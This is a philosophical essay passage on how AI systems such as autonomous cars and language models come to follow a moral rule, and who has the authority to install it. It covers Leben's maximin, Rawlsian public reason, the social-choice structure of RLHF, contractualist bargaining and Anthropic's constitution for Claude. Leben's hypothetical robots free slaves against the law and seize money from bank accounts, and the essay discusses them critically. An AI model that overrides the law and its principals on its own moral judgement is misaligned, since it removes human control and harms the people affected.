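Leben doubts that a moral rule needs general acceptance. He compares solving a moral problem to building a bridge. An engineer can take inspiration from the bridge-builders of ancient China, India and the Americas, but no culture's opinion decides whether the bridge will stand. If moral questions had no correct answers, he argues, programmers would have no defence against the charge of building in their own biases, and ethics would become a contest between groups lobbying for their favourite principles. Training a machine on people's moral judgements would not help, because it would copy their prejudices; a respected citizen of Aristotle's homeland, for example, probably owned slaves.

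Leben's best example is also about slavery. A plantation owner in nineteenth-century America would have seen a robot that freed his slaves as a villain, and in most southern states the robot would have been breaking the law. Leben calls the robot a "morally superior robot villain" and says it is not a villain. If a machine may act only on principles that everyone around it accepts, it seems the robot could not have freed the slaves.

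But one can condemn slavery without claiming that morality is objective. Rawls lists it among the practices that nobody could justify to everyone affected if they are regarded as free and equal. The owner's objection to the robot carries no weight because it depends on denying that equality. Leben also imagines industrial robots that suddenly shut down meat production and redistribute huge sums from the bank accounts of the wealthy. Plenty of people who regard their fellow citizens as equals would object to that, and they could give reasons that others should take seriously. Unlike an appeal to moral truth, Rawls's test distinguishes the two cases.

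Leben could reply that acceptance stops mattering once somebody has found the right answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, the demand for acceptable reasons depends on disagreement, since without it there would be little reason to ask for more than true principles. But finding the truth would not end the disagreement. Even if a sixteenth-century government had been right about salvation, it would not have been justified in forcing its religion on the other half of the population. Rawls treated secular philosophies the same way as religions, allowing people to bring them into political debate provided that they also offer political reasons in due course. The theory that morality exists to secure cooperation is one such secular philosophy.

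The comparison with bridges fails because people disagree about what moral rules are for, while almost everyone agrees that a bridge should not fall down. Leben reports that when he polled an audience of moral psychologists in 2017, all but one accepted that moral judgements evolved under pressure to cooperate. But someone can accept that account of morality's origin and still think that morality now has other purposes. Leben half concedes the point by inviting readers who doubt the connection between morality and cooperation to think of his subject as "cooperation for robots". Maximin is then a means to cooperation, a goal that people may or may not share.

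People who share the goal of cooperation still have to choose a rule, because several rules pass Leben's test of securing it, just as several bridge designs can span the same river. A town also decides whether it wants a bridge, where to put it and how much to spend.

Leben does accept one duty to the public, which is to make a machine's rule understandable. He contrasts Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, with AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Deep Blue's engineers could trace the reason for any move. Nobody could do this for AlphaGo, and one of the moves that helped it win was so strange that Sedol left the room. A hospital robot might do something equally strange, such as adding a pumpkin-spice scent to chemotherapy, and nobody would know whether it had made a mistake or a discovery. Leben therefore wants fixed and transparent rules. Maximin's transparency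 is an advantage, because people can argue about a rule only if they know what it is, though knowing it does not give them any power to change it.

### Every default contains a moral rule

Other defenders grant that maximin is a contested moral view but point out that the alternatives are too. A developer who trains a model to minimise average error lets small gains for many people outweigh a large loss for a few, as the utilitarian rule does. People who do badly under the model are living with a utilitarian decision, even if the developer has never heard of utilitarianism. Switching to minimax therefore replaces one theory with another.

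The rule built into pooled feedback is harder to see. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree with other critics of ordinary RLHF that combining everyone's feedback into a single target "already smuggles in a substantive answer" to the question of whose values count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* identifies that answer for the case where people's choices follow their preferences without error and each person supplies the same share of the comparisons on every question. Pooled RLHF can then have the same expected effect on people's welfare as a random dictatorship, a voting rule that picks one person by lot and does whatever that person wants.

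Suppose that 70 people in 100 always pick a detailed answer and 30 always pick a brief one. If the penalty strength β is 1 and the starting model writes both kinds equally often, the trained model writes the detailed answer 70% of the time, as if it chose one of the 100 people at random for each reply and followed that person's preference. If β is 0.25, it writes the detailed answer about 97% of the time. A developer who lowers β for technical reasons therefore moves the model from a lottery towards majority rule, perhaps without noticing.

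A random dictatorship has some merits. Nobody can gain by misreporting what they want, and if everyone wants the same thing, everyone gets it. But developers did not knowingly choose it. The same paper derives methods that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. Maximin, which protects the worst-off person, is a special case of these, so it and current practice are both options among several.

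Moral assumptions enter even earlier, when researchers decide what to ask. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, observe that researchers could ask people to make infinitely many comparisons, so somebody has to select a few. To find out whether a person values integrity, a researcher might ask about telling the truth when it is unkind, or keeping a promise under pressure. But the researcher must already have some idea of what integrity is to know that those questions are revealing. The answers also leave out people's reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the data look like a difference in taste, although each side has arguments that the other could examine.

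Average-error training also imposes a theory of justice, which refutes the argument that engineers should reject maximin to stay neutral. This does less to weaken the objection from Rawls, which never required neutrality. He accepted that some religions and philosophies would lose followers under a just constitution. He required a justification that people could accept, and a rule full of moral content can have one. Since average-error training imposes a theory, its users have to justify it too, but that doesn't justify maximin.

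Some defaults also commit people to more of a theory of justice than others do. Maximin ranks every possible distribution, whereas a rule that only excludes results below some minimum leaves the remaining choices to other people. People will still disagree about where to set the minimum, but they can compromise on a number more easily than on a theory of justice.

### Leaving the weights to society or to owners

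An engineer might try to avoid imposing anything by building the mechanism and letting others supply the values. Geisslinger and colleagues did this with the Munich planner, leaving its final weights to public debate. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez give such a division of labour a philosophical basis in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* In their view, a moral question concerns what I should do about other people's interests, while a political question concerns what we should do about our common ends and the means we have to achieve them.

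The same issue can raise both moral and political questions. If someone late for a meeting could pay to override some of their car's safety features, whether they should pay is a moral question, but whether anyone should be allowed to is a political one. Legislators also make a political choice when they decide how every car should trade safety against speed, even though a driver who makes that trade is making a moral choice. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues conclude that each community should select and rank its own ultimate ends, such as order, wellbeing, freedom and justice, and that good politics consists in promoting those ends successfully. A proof that maximin is the right moral rule would therefore not settle what cars in a particular country should do.

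This is better than leaving the decision to a company's engineers, but it offers little to people who are outvoted. If a community cares more about fast commuting than about cyclists' lives, an algorithm that endangers cyclists serves the community's goals well. Outvoted cyclists need protection that does not depend on those goals, such as Rawls's priority for basic rights.

Designers also keep more control than they seem to. The public can argue about the weights on total risk, equality and maximin, but by then the engineers have decided which principles appear in the formula and how to measure them. With equal weights, the planner can choose a path on which a crash is 300 times as likely as on another, because one of its terms ignores probability. People who voted for equal weights would be unlikely to expect this. To give the public a real choice, designers would have to show people what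 the car would do in many situations and let them reject the formula as well as adjust it.

Some designers would rather let each owner choose, which works when the choice mostly affects the person making it, as when a user asks a chatbot for shorter answers. It fails for crash rules because they also affect pedestrians, who don't choose the car's settings. Gogoll and Müller also use the prisoner's dilemma to argue that owners who each protect themselves can all end up in more danger. With individual settings, pedestrians would be subject to each car owner's preferences instead of a theory of justice imposed by the manufacturer.

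### Rules that the affected people would agree to

Contractualists want the people a system affects to choose its principles by a fair process. Gabriel argued for such an approach in 2020. Kazeev and Phan report that Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later rejected the idea that aligning an AI system means matching people's preferences, and proposed that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate its standards. The approach is appealing because people with different values can endorse the same principles, so no party simply imposes its view on the others. Different systems can also have different principles, because different people have a stake in them.

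Negotiating every decision would take far too long. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) therefore propose that machines approximate the outcome of negotiation. A system could follow a rule that people have already agreed on, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or simulate a negotiation using models of the people involved. For a new problem that affects many people, it could consult them, perhaps through a citizens' assembly. The system would choose among these methods by weighing their accuracy against the time and effort they require.

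To make this precise, Levine and colleagues suggest the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash. It multiplies together everyone's gains from an arrangement:

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ

Here Δuᵢ is how much better off person i would be than without any agreement. The system picks the method with the highest expected product after subtracting the resources the method uses. Suppose that following a rule gives an expected product of 15 and uses 1 unit of resources, while simulating a negotiation gives 18 and uses 5. The rule scores 14 and the simulation 13, so the system follows the rule. If higher stakes multiplied both products by 10, the rule would score 149 and the simulation 175, so the system would simulate the negotiation.

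The Nash product often disagrees with maximin. The next table shows three arrangements between Ana and Ben.

| Arrangement | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total | Product | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 9 | 11 | 18 | 2 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 3 |

The utilitarian rule picks P, the Nash product picks Q and maximin picks R. A machine that follows contractualist reasoning may therefore reject maximin, the rule Leben derived from that reasoning.

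The example also shows how a procedure can build in values. Suppose Ana would be 3 worse off than before without an agreement, and nothing else changes. Her gains are now 4, 5 and 6, so the products are 48, 45 and 24, and the Nash product is now highest for P, the arrangement that gives her least. Ana gets less because she has more to lose if the talks fail. Some people think this fairly reflects bargaining positions, but Rawls designed the veil of ignorance partly to keep such advantages out. Levine and colleagues mention other possible standards, such as principles that nobody could reasonably reject, but choosing among the standards means choosing between moral theories.

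Two further features of the method need a moral justification. Subtracting costs requires an exchange rate between a company's computing bill and other people's gains, and that rate determines whose cases get careful treatment. The product is designed for situations in which everyone can gain, but in a crash each manoeuvre may leave somebody with no gain, which would make the whole product zero. Contractualists would do better to apply it to traffic rules that people could agree on before setting off.

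Kazeev and Phan worry instead that people with bad values may write them into the agreement. Where bribery is routine, people might well agree on an assistant that helps arrange informal payments. Kazeev and Phan would therefore fix some goals in advance. A system should be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and people's differing values should shape only what those limits leave open. They recognise that critics will call these limits a product of one culture, and they have to defend the limits on their merits like anyone else.

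A contractualist can answer part of this worry by asking who takes part in the agreement. An agreement that helps officials collect bribes is fair only if the people who cannot afford the bribes had an equal say in it, and they would have good reason to refuse. But that answer assumes everyone is an equal from the start, which some cultures and many governments reject. Critics are right that no procedure is free of values, though the values in a fair procedure are easier to defend to an opponent than a complete theory of justice, because the procedure gives the opponent a chance to win.

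A simulated agreement has the same weakness as a social contract written by a machine, since nobody has actually agreed to either. At best, the simulation offers hypothetical consent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes as a stand-in for rational justification. The model of a person also cannot object to how it was built.

### Who installs the rule

Much of the dispute becomes clearer if one separates what a rule requires from who has the authority to install it. Belshaw makes this distinction in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, which discusses the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes the values it wants its language model Claude to have. He is troubled less by the document's contents than by who got to decide them. Whether people accept someone's authority to install a rule need not depend on whether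 they agree with the rule.

A manufacturer that chooses leximin for its cars can change the rule in the next software update without explaining why. Buyers can go to a competitor, but pedestrians and cyclists cannot. A private default like this is easiest to accept when it affects few people who didn't choose the product, or when the company can quickly correct a mistake.

A regulator could make leximin the standard for every car in the country. The rule would then bind many more people, but that would not necessarily make it a worse imposition. A regulator in a democracy has to publish the standard and can be required to give reasons for it, courts can review it, and voters can replace the government. On Rawls's account, even people who prefer the utilitarian rule could then have a duty to accept it. However, officials with little expertise might copy a manufacturer's formula and so make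 a private company's choice legally binding.

Citizens could also choose the rule themselves, through a referendum or an assembly of people selected by lot. This gives the clearest answer to the question of who had the right to make the car follow leximin. But citizens could still choose a bad rule, for example if a majority of drivers voted to put pedestrians at risk. The vote would need limits that protect everyone's basic rights, and voters would need to see what each rule does in ordinary traffic as well as in rare crashes.

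Whichever body decides, people need some way to challenge the rule afterwards. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up for it. In his example of predictive policing, software learns from biased arrest records, and the communities it affects most are the least able to get it corrected. Replacing the average with the minimum in its training objective would not make them any more able to do so. LaCroix therefore treats alignment as a continuing task for institutions, which must decide how designers set a system's goals, how others evaluate it, and how the people affected can contest its decisions.

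Maximin is easier to accept as a provisional standard than as a permanent one. Rawls refused to tie public reason permanently to one favoured conception of justice, because new groups might then be unable to make their claims heard. A maximin rule is consistent with that concern if it has a review date and a way for people to complain, but not if it is built deep into software that nobody outside the company can inspect.

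### A company's constitution for its model

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a default set by a private company. It draws on reasoning close to Rawls's but does not make that reasoning decisive. When a request might cause harm, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh many values, listed "in no particular order", including equal and fair treatment, the protection of vulnerable groups, personal autonomy and the benefits of innovation. Rawls ranked his principles strictly, but Claude has to use judgement, and other values on the list can outweigh the interests of the vulnerable.

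Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and look for the best way to respond to all of them. This resembles reasoning behind a veil of ignorance, because Claude usually cannot tell which of those people it is talking to. The resemblance is limited, though, because Leben's choosers do not know how many people are in each position, while Claude has to estimate those numbers. If someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, Claude should probably answer, since most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find.

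Suppose 999 of 1,000 senders would each gain 1 from an answer, and the other would use it to do 100 worth of harm to a stranger. The net gain is 899, which favours answering. Strict maximin would favour refusing if the stranger would end up worse off than anyone who went without an answer. Anthropic's guidance varies with the stakes. Claude should refuse some very dangerous requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, and it may grant others even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little damage. Rawls likewise thought extreme caution made sense only when the worst outcome was unacceptable.

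Anthropic has tried to give Claude's constitution wide appeal. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes Anthropic's hope that Claude will act in a way that people "across ethical traditions would recognize" as sensible. This resembles the search for an overlapping consensus and partly answers the objection about content.

Publishing Claude's constitution does not answer Belshaw's question about authority. People can read and criticise Anthropic's reasons, but the company decides whether their criticism changes anything. Mor, Abend and colleagues write in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the 84-page document names Claude as its primary audience, whereas for Rawls, public justification is an argument addressed to other people, who can accept or reject it.

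Anthropic (2023) experimented with giving the public a larger role. It collected people's views through Polis, an online tool that groups participants by their opinions, and used them to write a constitution of 75 principles for training a model. One principle is to choose the response that is "most fair and impartial". Participants agreed about most statements, though Polis identified two separate opinion groups. The participants influenced the content of the principles, but the company kept the power to decide how to turn their opinions into principles and what to do with the result.

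Having two groups brings back the problem of how to combine people's views. Suppose one group contains 70% of the participants and the other 30%, and only one of two principles can be adopted. The first has the support of 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller. The second has the support of 65% and 60%. Overall support is 69% for the first and 63.5% for the second, so a simple count picks the first. Ranking each principle by its support in the group that favours it least picks the second, by 60% to 20%.

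That ranking applies maximin again, this time to the choice of principles instead of the outcomes of a crash. It is easier to justify here, because the complaint about imposition is that some people cannot accept the rule. A principle with 60% support in both groups is less open to that complaint than one that 80% of a group do not support. The drawback is that any group, however small or unreasonable, can lower a principle's rank by refusing to support it. Rawls avoids this by asking what people could reasonably accept, but somebody has to judge which refusals are reasonable.
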